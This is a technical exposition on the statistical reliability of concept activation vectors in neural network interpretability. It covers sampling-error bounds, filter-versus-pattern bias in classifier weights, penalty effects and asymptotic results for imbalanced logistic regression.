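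Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, prove a bound that applies directly to e:

P( ‖e‖² > tr(V) + 2√(t·tr(V²)) + 2t‖V‖ ) ≤ exp(−t)

Here ‖V‖ is the largest variance of e in any direction. Setting t = ln(1/δ) makes the failure probability δ. In the example with 50 examples per group and δ = 0.05, the bound on ‖e‖² is 34.8, so the error has length at most 5.9. This bound exceeds the length of v, so the arcsine rule gives no bound on the angle until each group has 194 examples.

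We can do better by separating the part of the error along v from the part perpendicular to it, because only the perpendicular part turns the estimate. Let s be a limit on how far the error can shorten the estimate along v, and let B be a limit on the squared length of the perpendicular part. If each limit fails with probability at most δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

tan(angle between c and v) ≤ √B / (‖v‖ − s)

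provided that s is smaller than ‖v‖. The sub-Gaussian assumption gives s = √(2 ln(2/δ)·q), where q is the variance of e along v. The inequality of Hsu and colleagues gives B, with t = ln(2/δ) and with V restricted to directions perpendicular to v.

For 50 examples per group, s is 0.54 and √B is 5.94, so the angle is at most 67.5° with 95% probability. This is a complete guarantee of the kind described at the start, but a weak one. The table gives the figures for other sample sizes.

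| Concept examples | Reference examples | Expected squared error | Typical alignment | Alignment guaranteed with 95% probability | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30.7 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 76% |
| 50 | unlimited | 15.4 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 82% |
| 200 | 200 | 7.7 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 86% |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 92% |

The guaranteed alignment is fairly close to the typical alignment, so the guarantee is weak mostly because the samples are small rather than because the proof is loose. Hsu and colleagues also describe their inequality as essentially tight for Gaussian noise in a regression example.

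### Effective rank

The number of dimensions enters these bounds only through the covariance. If the noise is large in a few directions and tiny in the rest, a layer with 100,000 dimensions can behave like a much smaller one. The effective rank measures this:

R = tr(V)/‖V‖

It equals d when the noise is the same in all directions and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. Minsker and Wei (2017), in *Estimation of the covariance structure of heavy-tailed distributions*, use an "intrinsic dimension" of this kind in place of d when they bound the error of an estimated covariance matrix. For a difference of means, the inequality tr(V²) ≤ ‖V‖·tr(V) turns the bound of Hsu and colleagues into a simpler one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

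‖e‖ ≤ √‖V‖ · (√R + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

Suppose the noise in the example had variance 1 in 50 directions and none in the others. With 50 examples per group, the expected squared error would drop from 30.7 to 2, and the typical alignment would rise from 0.48 to 0.90.

However, a low effective rank does not help if the total variance stays the same. Concentrating the original variance of 768 in ten directions leaves the expected squared error at 30.7. It also makes the error less predictable, because there are fewer independent errors to average out. The 95% bound on the squared error rises from 34.8 to 82.8. An analyst therefore needs to check the trace as well as the effective rank. The trace is much easier to estimate than the full covariance matrix. In the example, 50 pictures give the trace of Σ₂ to within about 1%.

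### Why classification accuracy certifies little

An alignment of 0.48 sounds useless, but a CAV this far off can still classify. When we project new activations onto c at unit length, the two groups' averages are ‖v‖ times the alignment apart, or 1.43 in the example. The noise along c has standard deviation 1. If it is Gaussian and the threshold lies halfway between the averages,

accuracy = Φ(‖v‖ · alignment / 2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%

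where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The true direction would reach only 93%. Schnoor and colleagues derive a more general formula that predicts accuracy from the means and covariances of the CAV and the activations, and it also gives 76% here.

The same CAV is about 99.9% accurate on the examples used to compute it. The two sample means are ‖c‖ ≈ 6.3 apart, over four times the true separation along c, because the CAV has fitted the noise in those means. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence that the CAV is close to the true concept direction.

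Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but converting it to an alignment requires knowing ‖v‖. An accuracy of 76% could come from a perfectly aligned CAV for a weak concept, with ‖v‖ = 1.43, or from a CAV 62° away from the true direction of a strong concept. If ‖v‖ were 10, an alignment of only 0.48 would give 99% accuracy.

Accuracy can level off with far fewer examples than are needed to estimate the direction accurately, which matters for advice about sample sizes. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept because accuracy stayed high above that number in three networks. If v had length 6 in the example, 60 examples per group would give an accuracy of 98.9%, close to the best possible 99.9%, but an alignment of only 0.76, an angle of 40°.

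### Estimating the alignment from data

The length of v is unknown in practice, but it is possible to estimate it. Since E‖c‖² = ‖v‖² + tr(V), subtracting an estimate of the trace from ‖c‖² gives an unbiased estimate of ‖v‖². In the example, this is about 39.7 − 30.7 = 9, with a standard error of about 2. The analyst can then estimate the alignment as

√(1 − tr(V)/‖c‖²)

If the result is close to zero or the number under the root is negative, the examples don't establish a direction. The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, because a guarantee would also have to account for the error in ‖v‖ and V.

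Published figures on stability allow a similar calculation. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeatedly computed FastCAVs for eight networks, using the same 60 concept images each time and a new set of 60 random images. The average cosine between the CAVs ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across the networks, and their average accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

These cosines overstate closeness to v because all the CAVs share the error from the concept images. Write E₁ and E₂ for the expected squared errors from the random and concept images. Two such CAVs have a cosine of about

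A = (‖v‖² + E₂) / (‖v‖² + E₁ + E₂)

If E₁ = E₂, A would be 0.5 even if v = 0 and the CAVs contained only noise. Under the same assumption, E₁ = E₂, the alignment with v is √(2A − 1), which is 0.45 for the network with the least stable CAVs and 0.81 for the one with the most stable. If the concept images vary less than the random ones, the alignment is higher, but it can't exceed √A, which is 0.78 and 0.91 for the same two networks. These are rough conversions of averages over many concepts and layers, but they suggest that sampling error is considerable in real networks at the sample sizes analysts commonly use.

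### Why a better method can't remove the sampling error

A cleverer method might seem able to get closer to v from the same examples. In the additive model with equal Gaussian noise in all directions, none can do so for every v. The argument is a standard one for estimating a mean. Let s² now stand for 1/n + 1/N, and suppose that each entry of v comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The best estimator then has an average squared error of

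d·s²τ² / (s² + τ²)

which approaches d·s² as τ grows. No method can therefore guarantee an expected squared error below d·s² for every v. The difference of means has exactly this error, which is 30.7 in the example.

This does not quite answer the question for directions, because rescaling an estimator can reduce its squared error without changing its direction. In the example, multiplying c by 0.23 cuts the expected squared error from 30.7 to about 7 and leaves every angle the same.

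To bound the error in the direction itself, suppose v has length 3 and is equally likely to point anywhere. Fix the average of the two population means, weighted by sample size, so that only c carries information about v. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of v given the data is proportional to exp(c·v/s²). This density is symmetric around c and highest in the direction of c, so no other direction has a better expected alignment with v. Any other method, including a trained classifier, must do at least as badly as the difference of means for some v.

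An analyst can get around this limit by knowing something about v or collecting different data. For example, if only k entries of v are known to be nonzero, standard results on sparse means let the analyst replace d in the bound with a number of order k·log(d/k). Suppose v has ten nonzero entries of 0.95 each. With 50 examples per group, the noise in each entry of c has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the analyst can set every entry smaller than 0.73 to zero. This removes nearly all the noise and keeps about 86% of the entries where v is nonzero, which raises the alignment from 0.48 to about 0.9.

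Sparsity is a strong assumption for a neural network, though. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network with more features than units stores each feature as a combination of units. A concept could be sparse in another basis, but the analyst would need to know which one. Low effective rank is a safer assumption because it concerns the noise, which the analyst can measure. Using pairs of edited inputs avoids much of the problem because the shared distractors cancel within each pair.

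### How the assumptions can fail

The most dangerous assumption is that the distractors have the same average in both groups. If their averages are m₂ in the concept group and m₁ in the reference group, c converges to v + m₂ − m₁. The analyst can't detect this bias from the activations alone, because a constant difference in brightness looks exactly like part of the concept. The analyst can label suspected distractors and compare their averages, or build a second CAV from a different source of pictures. If the squared distance between two independent CAVs is much larger than the sum of the traces of their covariance matrices, at least one source has its own bias. *ConEx* compares each concept with other concepts rather than with random pictures, so its reference average depends on which other concepts are included, and correlated concepts cause the same kind of bias.

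Differences in spread are less serious because the covariance formula already allows for them. Schmalwasser and colleagues found signs of such a difference when they trained support vector machines on activations. In ResNet50, 98% of the random images became support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary, compared with 77% of the concept images. They suggest that images sharing a concept may have more compact activations. An analyst can check this by comparing the traces of the two sample covariances. For a fixed total number of examples, the error is smallest when n/N = √(tr Σ₂ / tr Σ₁), so the more variable group should get more examples.

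The model also gives every concept example the same shift. If stripes vary in strength but not in direction, c converges to v times the average strength, which doesn't affect the angle, and the concept set has extra variance only along v. If the shifts point in different directions, as with the vertical and horizontal stripes, the concept set has extra variance in several directions, and its examples may form separate clusters.

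Dependence between examples makes the sampling error larger than the formula predicts. Suppose the 50 concept examples are five crops from each of ten photographs, and crops from the same photograph have a noise correlation of 0.5. The 50 crops are then equivalent to only 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17 independent examples, and the typical alignment falls from 0.48 to 0.36. The analyst can detect this dependence by checking whether activations from the same photograph are closer together than activations from different ones. The analyst can then correct for it by counting photographs rather than crops, or by resampling whole photographs when estimating V.

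The sub-Gaussian assumption affects the failure probability rather than the expected error. Schnoor and colleagues argue that network activations satisfy a related condition, because each layer can stretch distances by only a limited factor. This makes the assumption plausible, but the constants may be poor. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) notes that a large sub-Gaussian parameter gives loose bounds.

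The guarantee can be much weaker when the analyst knows only that activations are bounded. A typical noise vector in the example has a length of about 28. If the analyst knew only that none was longer than 30, the sub-Gaussian bound would have to use a variance of 900 in every direction instead of 1, and the 95% bound on the error length would rise from 5.9 to 177. Hsu and colleagues also prove an inequality for bounded vectors that uses the vectors' actual total variance, which lowers the bound to about 35.

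Heavy tails show up as a few examples very far from their group's mean, or as a CAV whose direction changes noticeably when the analyst leaves out one example. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys estimators that achieve sub-Gaussian error even for such data. Many of them use the median-of-means idea, which splits the examples into blocks, averages each block and takes a suitable median of the averages. Using one of these estimators for each group's mean makes the difference of means more robust, but the lower bound still applies.

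### Concept examples in the reference set

Random reference pictures will sometimes show the concept. Suppose that a share p of them do, and that they are a random sample of the concept population. The average reference activation is then b + p·v, so the difference of means converges to

(b + v) − (b + p·v) = (1 − p)·v

The estimate gets shorter but keeps its direction. The mixture also adds variance to the reference set, but only along v. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels in the concept set. If a share p′ of that set is actually a random sample of concept-free pictures, the scaling factor becomes 1 − p − p′, and the estimate keeps its direction as long as this factor is positive.

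With finitely many examples, concept pictures in the reference group slightly reduce the alignment, because they shrink the signal but not the noise. If 10% of the reference pictures show the concept, v effectively has length 2.7 instead of 3, and the typical alignment with 50 examples per group falls from 0.48 to 0.44. Increasing both groups to about 62 examples brings it back to about 0.48.

The result assumes random mixing. If all the striped pictures in the reference set are photographs of shirts, for example, they also bring in the average distractors of shirt photographs, so the difference of means turns away from "shirt" as well as getting shorter. An analyst who finds striped pictures among the references should check whether they look like the concept set before leaving them in.

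## Bounding the bias of classifier weights

With unlimited examples and distractors that have the same average in both groups, a difference of means matches v exactly, but a classifier's weights usually don't. The remaining angle between the weights and v is the bias of a filter-CAV.

### Why the best classifier points away from v

Take the additive model again, with noise covariance Σ in both groups. A linear classifier computes the score w · a for each activation. The average scores of the two groups differ by w · v, and the score varies within each group with variance wᵀΣw. If the noise is Gaussian and the groups are equally common, the accuracy at the best threshold is

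accuracy = Φ( w·v / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

The best weights therefore maximise the ratio of separation to noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is at

w ∝ Σ⁻¹v

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of v that lie in noisy directions and enlarges the parts that lie in quiet ones.

The training method makes little difference to this result. Least-squares regression on the labels converges to Σ⁻¹v for any noise distribution. Logistic regression and a support vector machine with a negligible penalty also converge to it when the noise is Gaussian. Both minimise a convex loss, so if two weight vectors match on each group's average score, the one whose scores vary less within groups has the lower expected loss.

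A case with two units shows the size of the effect. Let v = (1, 0), give each unit independent noise of variance 1, and add a distractor that contributes another unit of variance along (1, −1)/√2. Both units then have variance 1.5 and their covariance is −0.5, so

Σ⁻¹v = (0.75, 0.25)

The weights point along (3, 1), which is 18.4° from v. The concept has no effect on unit 2, but the distractor moves the two units in opposite directions, so adding a third of unit 2 to unit 1 cancels part of the distractor's effect. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy is enough to tilt the CAV this far. Weights along v would classify 65.8% of new examples correctly, and the best weights classify 66.7%.

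### Filters and patterns

This argument came to CAV research from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain carries out a task. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Haufe and colleagues contrast the designer of a brain-computer interface, who needs only a filter to decode what a patient intends, with a surgeon, who needs the pattern to know which tissue serves a function before cutting.

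Their simplest example has the same structure as the toy layer with stripes and brightness. One channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, another records only the heartbeat, and the best weights are (1, −1). Nonzero weights on both channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

The angle can be much larger than 18.4°. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the two groups have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights point along (1, 2), so the second channel, which has no information about the groups, gets twice the weight of the first, which has all of it. These weights are 63.4° from the difference of means. They still classify better than the informative channel alone, as their score has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for that channel.

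Haufe and colleagues also prove that every filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single concept, the conversion is

pattern ∝ Σₐw

where Σₐ is the covariance of the activations over both groups together. Applied to the weights (3, 1), it gives a vector along (1, 0), as it should. The matrix has the same role as M in the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. The conversion is now an ordinary tool in neuroimaging. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity with a ready-made software implementation.

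The conversion doesn't require the full covariance matrix, because the entries of Σₐw are the covariances between each unit and the classifier's score. An analyst who already has a filter-CAV can compute its pattern and measure the angle between the two to estimate the bias. The result still has sampling error. For least-squares weights and a binary label, the pattern is the difference of means, so converting a filter estimates v no better than computing that difference directly.

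Haufe and colleagues write that an analyst can read filter weights as a pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated. The exact condition is that v is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying v by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. The weights can therefore point away from v when the units are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, and they still point along v when the units are correlated, as long as v is an eigenvector.

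### Rotated noise and scaled units

Pahde and colleagues apply the argument to CAVs in two toy cases. Both start from two units with independent noise of variance σ² and a concept that raises only the first unit, so v = (1, 0).

In the rotation case, they add a distractor of variance 1 along (sin τ, cos τ) and vary the angle τ. All weight vectors of the form (1, w₂) separate the group means equally well, so the best one is the one with the least noise in its score. Pahde and colleagues show that this is

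w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

With σ² = 1 and τ = 45°, w₂ is −1/3, again an error of 18.4°. The error grows as the independent noise shrinks, because cancelling the distractor then matters most. With σ² = 0.01 and τ = 80°, the distractor is only 10° from v, and the best weights are 77° from v. As the independent noise approaches zero, the weights approach a right angle to the distractor, however close the distractor is to v.

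Pahde and colleagues then prove that reducing the variance of the scores raises the expected log-likelihood of a logistic regression, so training favours the tilted weights. Their proof for support vector machines assumes that the sample is large and a plane separates the groups perfectly, but Gaussian groups eventually overlap as the sample grows. The convexity argument above allows errors, so it avoids this problem. They also tried a version with 1,024 dimensions and 100 further distractors, in which the pattern-CAV stayed close to v but the support vector machine's weights did not.

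In the scaling case, Pahde and colleagues multiply the first unit by 1,000. The difference of means grows along with the unit, while the classifier's weight on it shrinks by the same factor, as in the earlier change of coordinates. They present this as another way for filters to diverge, but it works differently from rotation. The concept lies exactly along the scaled axis, so the population weights still point along (1, 0) and there is no bias. The divergence comes from small errors in the fitted weights. If a sample gives (1, 0.01), the error is 0.6°. After scaling, the same classifier has weights (0.001, 0.01), and the error is 84°. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that weights exactly along the scaled axis would not move, and they attribute the divergence in that case to noise and limited numerical precision. If the concept involved both units, the population weights would also be biased.

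### The largest possible angle

These examples raise the question of how large the bias can get when we know only the noise levels. Let s₁ be the largest variance of the noise in any direction and s₂ the smallest. Their ratio κ = s₁/s₂ is the condition number of Σ. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, then leads to

alignment of Σ⁻¹v with v ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

The following derivation is elementary and does not come from the CAV literature. Every eigenvalue μ of Σ⁻¹ lies between 1/s₁ and 1/s₂, so (μ − 1/s₁)(1/s₂ − μ) cannot be negative. Multiply this product out for each eigenvalue, weight it by the squared component of v along the matching eigenvector, and add up the results. With w = Σ⁻¹v, this gives

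(1/s₁ + 1/s₂) v·w ≥ ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/(s₁s₂) ≥ 2‖v‖‖w‖/√(s₁s₂)

The last step holds because the sum of the squares of two numbers is at least twice the product of the two numbers. Dividing by ‖v‖‖w‖ and by the bracket on the left gives the bound. Equivalently, the sine of the angle is at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

| Condition number κ | Smallest possible alignment | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.943 | 19.5° |
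| 5 | 0.745 | 41.8° |
| 10 | 0.575 | 54.9° |
| 20 | 0.426 | 64.8° |
| 100 | 0.198 | 78.6° |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 88.9° |

In the two-unit case, the variance is 2 along the distractor and 1 at right angles to it, so κ = 2. The error is 18.4°, close to the limit of 19.5°. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, κ ≈ 19.7 and the error is 63.4°, against a limit of 64.6°. No tighter bound can be derived from κ alone, because for every κ some direction v reaches the limit.

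To guarantee an angle below 20° this way, κ must be at most about 2.04, so the noisiest direction can have only about twice the variance of the quietest. There is no obvious reason for a trained network's activations to be this uniform. A single almost constant unit makes s₂ tiny and κ huge, even if that unit is unrelated to the concept.

The worst case is also unusual, because it requires v to lie close to the noisiest direction but not exactly along it, at an angle of 5.7° when κ = 100. If v instead pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the bias would typically be about 2° if the noise had variance 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and about 44° if it had variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. The condition number is the same in both cases, so the bias depends on the whole spectrum of variances and on where v lies within it. But v is unknown,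 and nothing ensures that it is random with respect to the noise, so an analyst who wants a guarantee for every v has to use the worst case.

### How a penalty turns the weights

Analysts rarely train a probe without some penalty on large weights, and the penalty changes the direction. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus ρ‖w‖², where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With unlimited data, its weights point along

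w ∝ (Σ + ρI)⁻¹v

The penalty has the same effect as adding noise of variance ρ in every direction. As ρ grows, this added noise dominates Σ, and the weights turn towards v. In the two-unit case, the weights point along (1.5 + ρ, 0.5).

The Kantorovich bound applies to the penalised weights too, with s₁ + ρ and s₂ + ρ as the extreme variances. It becomes

sin(angle) ≤ (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂ + 2ρ)

The table applies this formula to noise with variances between 1 and 100, and the last column gives the actual angle in the two-unit case.

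| Penalty ρ | Largest possible angle, variances from 1 to 100 | Angle in the two-unit case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6° | 18.4° |
| 1 | 74.0° | 11.3° |
| 10 | 54.9° | 2.5° |
| 100 | 19.2° | 0.3° |
| 1,000 | 2.7° | less than 0.1° |

Setting ρ equal to the largest variance s₁ keeps the angle below 19.5° for every v, however small s₂ is. This bound on the bias of a filter-CAV is usable because it requires only an upper limit on the largest variance and no information about the low-variance directions. It covers only the bias under the additive model, and weights fitted to a finite sample have further errors.

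Schnoor and colleagues derive the limit for a large penalty directly from the sample. With equally many examples in each group, the ridge weights approach half the difference of means. Their calculation neglects the sample covariance relative to the penalty, so the penalty must be large compared with the variances of the activations. Because their regression has no intercept, unequal groups would give the larger group's mean more weight in the limit, which mixes the overall average activation into the CAV. Centring the activations or fitting an intercept fixes this.

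Logistic regression behaves similarly, because a very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where the loss is nearly linear in them. Its slope there is proportional to the difference of means, so the weights point nearly in that direction. A support vector machine with balanced groups has the same limit. The difference of means and the unpenalised classifier are therefore two ends of one family of CAVs, and the strength of the penalty determines where a filter-CAV falls between them.

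Analysts often choose the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on held-out examples. Under the accuracy formula, population accuracy is highest with no penalty, because Σ⁻¹v is already the best classifier. Tuning for accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights move towards v. Pahde and colleagues consider this dependence on the penalty a practical disadvantage of filter-CAVs, since a difference of means has nothing to tune.

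The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Strengthening the penalty sets more weights to zero until only the unit with the largest difference between the group means is left, so it doesn't lead to v. If v is spread equally over 100 units, the alignment is then only 0.1. Haufe and colleagues propose putting a sparsity penalty on the pattern instead, which makes sense if the concept affects few units. A sparse filter instead requires the assumption that a few units are enough to read the concept out.

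### Rescaling and whitening

Another common step is to divide each unit by its standard deviation before training. This makes all the variances equal but does not change the correlations. In the two-unit case, both units already have variance 1.5, so rescaling leaves the error at 18.4°.

Rescaling helps when the variances differ, provided that the analyst converts the result back correctly. Let D be the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. An unpenalised classifier trained on the rescaled activations has weights DΣ⁻¹v. Converting them back as weights means dividing each entry by its standard deviation, which returns Σ⁻¹v, so the rescaling has had no effect. Converting them back as a shift in the activations means multiplying by the standard deviations, which gives

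D²Σ⁻¹v

In Haufe and colleagues' example, this vector is (1.02, 0.30), and the error falls from 63.4° to 16.4°. If the units were uncorrelated, D² would equal Σ and the error would be zero. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling also brought filter-CAVs closer to the measured concept direction in VGG16, though not as close as pattern-CAVs.

Whitening goes further and replaces each activation a with Σ^(−1/2)a. The noise is then uncorrelated and has variance 1 in every direction, so κ = 1 and the classifier's weights and the difference of means both point along Σ^(−1/2)v. They differ again in the original coordinates, because converting this vector back as a shift gives v and converting it back as weights gives Σ⁻¹v. The analyst therefore still has to choose between a pattern and a filter. Whitening also has the earlier problem of estimating all of Σ from a few dozen pictures.

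### Probes that use correlated features

So far the distractors have had the same average in both groups. A classifier can also pick up a feature that is correlated with the concept label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even in very favourable conditions where the concept's own features are sufficient for the classification.

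They assume that some units respond only to the concept and the rest only to other things, and that the concept's units alone separate the labels perfectly. Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression also converges to the maximum-margin solution on separable data under mild conditions. A classifier that uses only the concept's units has some examples nearest its boundary. If the other units could also separate those examples by label, the trained probe gives the other units nonzero weight, because a small weight on them moves the nearest examples further from the boundary and the remaining examples have distance to spare.

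This can happen with only four examples, as an invented case shows. Suppose the concept drives unit 1 and something unrelated drives unit 2. The concept group has activations (1, 0.5) and (3, −2), and the reference group has their negatives. Using unit 1 alone separates the groups with a margin of 1, but the largest possible margin is 1.12, with weights along (1, 0.5), so the probe is 26.6° from v. Unit 2 gets a positive weight although its average is lower in the concept group, because only the examples nearest the boundary determine the weights. The difference of means uses all the examples and points along (4, −1.5), which is 20.6° from v on the other side.

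This result is relevant to CAVs because their training sets are often separable. It also shows a limit of the Kantorovich bound, which assumes that distractors are unrelated to the label and that there is enough data for the population formula to apply.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on a method that removes a concept from a text classifier by repeatedly training a probe and projecting its direction out of the activations. They started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing, but the method also removed features that the classifiers needed for their own task. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, and did so faster when number words and length were more strongly correlated.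 On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy also fell to the level of guessing at every correlation tested except zero.

They acknowledge that their theorems assume fixed activations, though their experiments do not. They also suggest checking a probe by finding examples in which the usual correlation is reversed, such as negation without contradiction, and comparing its accuracy on them with that of a probe trained on data where the other label is constant. A large gap is evidence that the probe relies on the correlated feature, but it doesn't give the angle between the probe's direction and the concept's. As an alternative to probes, they suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, which is also the idea behind the paired shift. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later showed a related problem in images with the probes they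 trained on the wrong pictures.

### When the weights are the right target

Distance from v has counted as error so far, but for some purposes the analyst wants the filter. If the "true direction" means the one that best reveals whether an input shows the concept, then the target is Σ⁻¹v by definition. The filter has no bias relative to this target, and the difference of means is off by the same angle that separates the filter from v.

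Pahde and colleagues accept this for applications that depend on detecting concepts. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which projects activations onto a set of CAVs and fits a linear classifier to the results. The final classifier can compensate for CAVs that point in slightly wrong directions, but it can't recover information lost in the projection. They expect filter-CAVs to do better in such models.

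The same inequality limits how much an analyst loses by using v for detection. The ratio of separation to noise along v is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) times the best possible ratio. In the two-unit case the ratio is 6% below its best value, which is why the accuracy was 65.8% along v and 66.7% with the filter. With κ = 100 the ratio could fall to about a fifth of its best value. An analyst using v would then detect a concept with about 65% accuracy when the filter detects it with 97.7%, even if the analyst knew v exactly.

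## What more random examples are proved to achieve

Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N result, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the closest published analysis of the benefit of adding reference pictures. It doesn't guarantee that a CAV is close to v, because of its assumptions and the limit that follows from them.

### The setting and the theorem

The n concept activations x₁, …, xₙ are fixed, with mean x̄. The N reference activations z₁, …, z_N are independent draws from a population F₀. The CAV is the weight vector β_N of a logistic regression with intercept α_N, chosen to maximise

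Σᵢ log σ(α + β·(xᵢ − x̄)) + Σⱼ log(1 − σ(α + β·(zⱼ − x̄))) − (λ/2)‖β‖²

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and λ is the strength of the penalty. Subtracting x̄ everywhere changes the intercept but not the weights. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The reference population surrounds x̄. For some positive ε and δ, and for every unit vector ω, P((z − x̄)·ω > ε) > δ. In every direction from x̄, in other words, there is some minimum share of the references.
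2. N·exp(α_N) converges to a finite constant A∞, so the intercept falls like −log N.
3. β_N converges to a fixed vector β∞.
4. E[‖z‖² exp(2β·z)] is finite for every β, which rules out heavy tails. Gaussian and bounded activations satisfy this.

The third assumption takes for granted that the CAV has a limit. The theorem then describes the fluctuations around it:

√N (β_N − β∞) → Normal(0, C)

for a fixed covariance matrix C. Under one more technical condition, uniform integrability, which stops rare extreme draws from dominating the variance, the covariance of β_N is C/N plus smaller terms. The total variance therefore falls as 1/N, and ten times as many references cut it tenfold. Concept sensitivity is linear in the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate, although the variance of the TCAV score can level off.

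### Owen's argument

The proof builds on Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, who studied what happens when one class stays small and the other grows without limit, as in fraud detection. With so many references, the classifier gives each one a tiny probability of showing the concept, roughly (A∞/N)·exp(β·(z − x̄)). Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero then gives two conditions in the limit:

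A∞ · E[exp(β∞·(z − x̄))] = n

E[z·exp(β∞·z)] / E[exp(β∞·z)] = x̄ − (λ/n)β∞

The first equation means that the probabilities over all the references add up to n. The left side of the second equation is the mean of the reference population after weighting each reference z by exp(β∞·z). Without a penalty, the classifier therefore reweights the reference population so that its mean matches the concept mean x̄.

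Wenkmann and Garreau analyze the fluctuations by adapting a proof from Goldman and Zhang's *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022). They expand the derivative of the objective around β∞ to write the error β_N − β∞ as an average of N independent terms multiplied by a matrix that converges. The central limit theorem then gives the error's limiting distribution. They extend the original proof to include the penalty and random variation in the intercept.

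Owen's one-dimensional examples show why the assumptions matter when there is no penalty. With standard normal references and a single concept example at 1, the weight falls from 1.57 at N = 10 to 1.0003 at N = 100,000, close to its limit of 1. With references spread evenly between 0 and 1 and concept examples at 0.5 and 2, the concept mean is 1.25, and no reweighting of the references can give them that mean. The weight then rises from 2.85 to 9.54 over the same range of N without leveling off. With heavy-tailed Cauchy references, the weight instead goes to zero.

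The surrounding condition can easily fail in a layer of ReLU units, whose activations are never negative. If one unit is zero for all 50 concept pictures, x̄ is also zero in that unit, so no reference can lie below it. Wenkmann and Garreau check the condition on their tabular data by plotting two principal components, but a two-dimensional plot can't show that it holds in every direction.

Fortunately, a positive penalty makes the first three assumptions unnecessary. The argument is standard but does not appear in their paper. Write α = a − log N and add the constant n·log N to the objective. By the law of large numbers, the objective then converges for each fixed a and β to

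n·a − eᵃ·E[exp(β·(z − x̄))] − (λ/2)‖β‖²

This function is strictly concave and has a single maximizer. When concave functions converge to such a function at every point, their maximizers converge to its maximizer, so β_N has a limit whenever the fourth assumption holds. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) proves convergence without a penalty when the reference population surrounds every concept example.

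### What the CAV converges to

Wenkmann and Garreau do not give a formula for β∞, but one follows from their second condition when the references are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. This derivation is not in their paper. Weighting a Gaussian population by exp(β·z) moves its mean to μ₀ + Σ₀β, so the condition becomes

μ₀ + Σ₀β∞ = x̄ − (λ/n)β∞

and therefore

β∞ = (Σ₀ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀)

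With λ = 0, this is Owen's formula Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀).

Whether or not the reference distribution is Gaussian, the limit depends on the concept set only through its size n and its mean x̄. Owen tested the unpenalised version of this result on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their mean gave scores that had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original scores. The limit therefore can't be used to tell whether a concept set is coherent. Fifty similar pictures of stripes and fifty pictures split evenly between vertical and horizontal stripes give the same CAV in the limit if their means are equal. Owen suggests looking for clusters among the rare examples and fitting a separate regression to each.

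Glasserman and Li explain that, with so little information, the classifier in effect finds the best way to separate the references from a hypothetical concept population. Of all populations with mean x̄, this is the one most similar to the references, measured by relative entropy. If the references are Gaussian, it has the same covariance as they do, whatever the covariance of the real concept population.

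The formula doesn't guarantee that β∞ is close to the true concept direction. More references don't remove the noise in x̄ or any difference between the groups' average distractors. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and 50 concept examples, the noise in x̄ alone leaves x̄ − μ₀ about 53° from v. The matrix multiplying this vector can turn it further, as with any filter-CAV.

The theorem would hold even if the analyst chose 50 pictures at random and labelled them "striped", because its assumptions don't require the concept examples to have anything in common. The CAV would converge at the same 1/N rate to a direction determined by the mean of those 50 pictures. Proving that the CAV is close to v would require an assumption about where the concept examples come from, but the theorem treats them as fixed and makes no such assumption.

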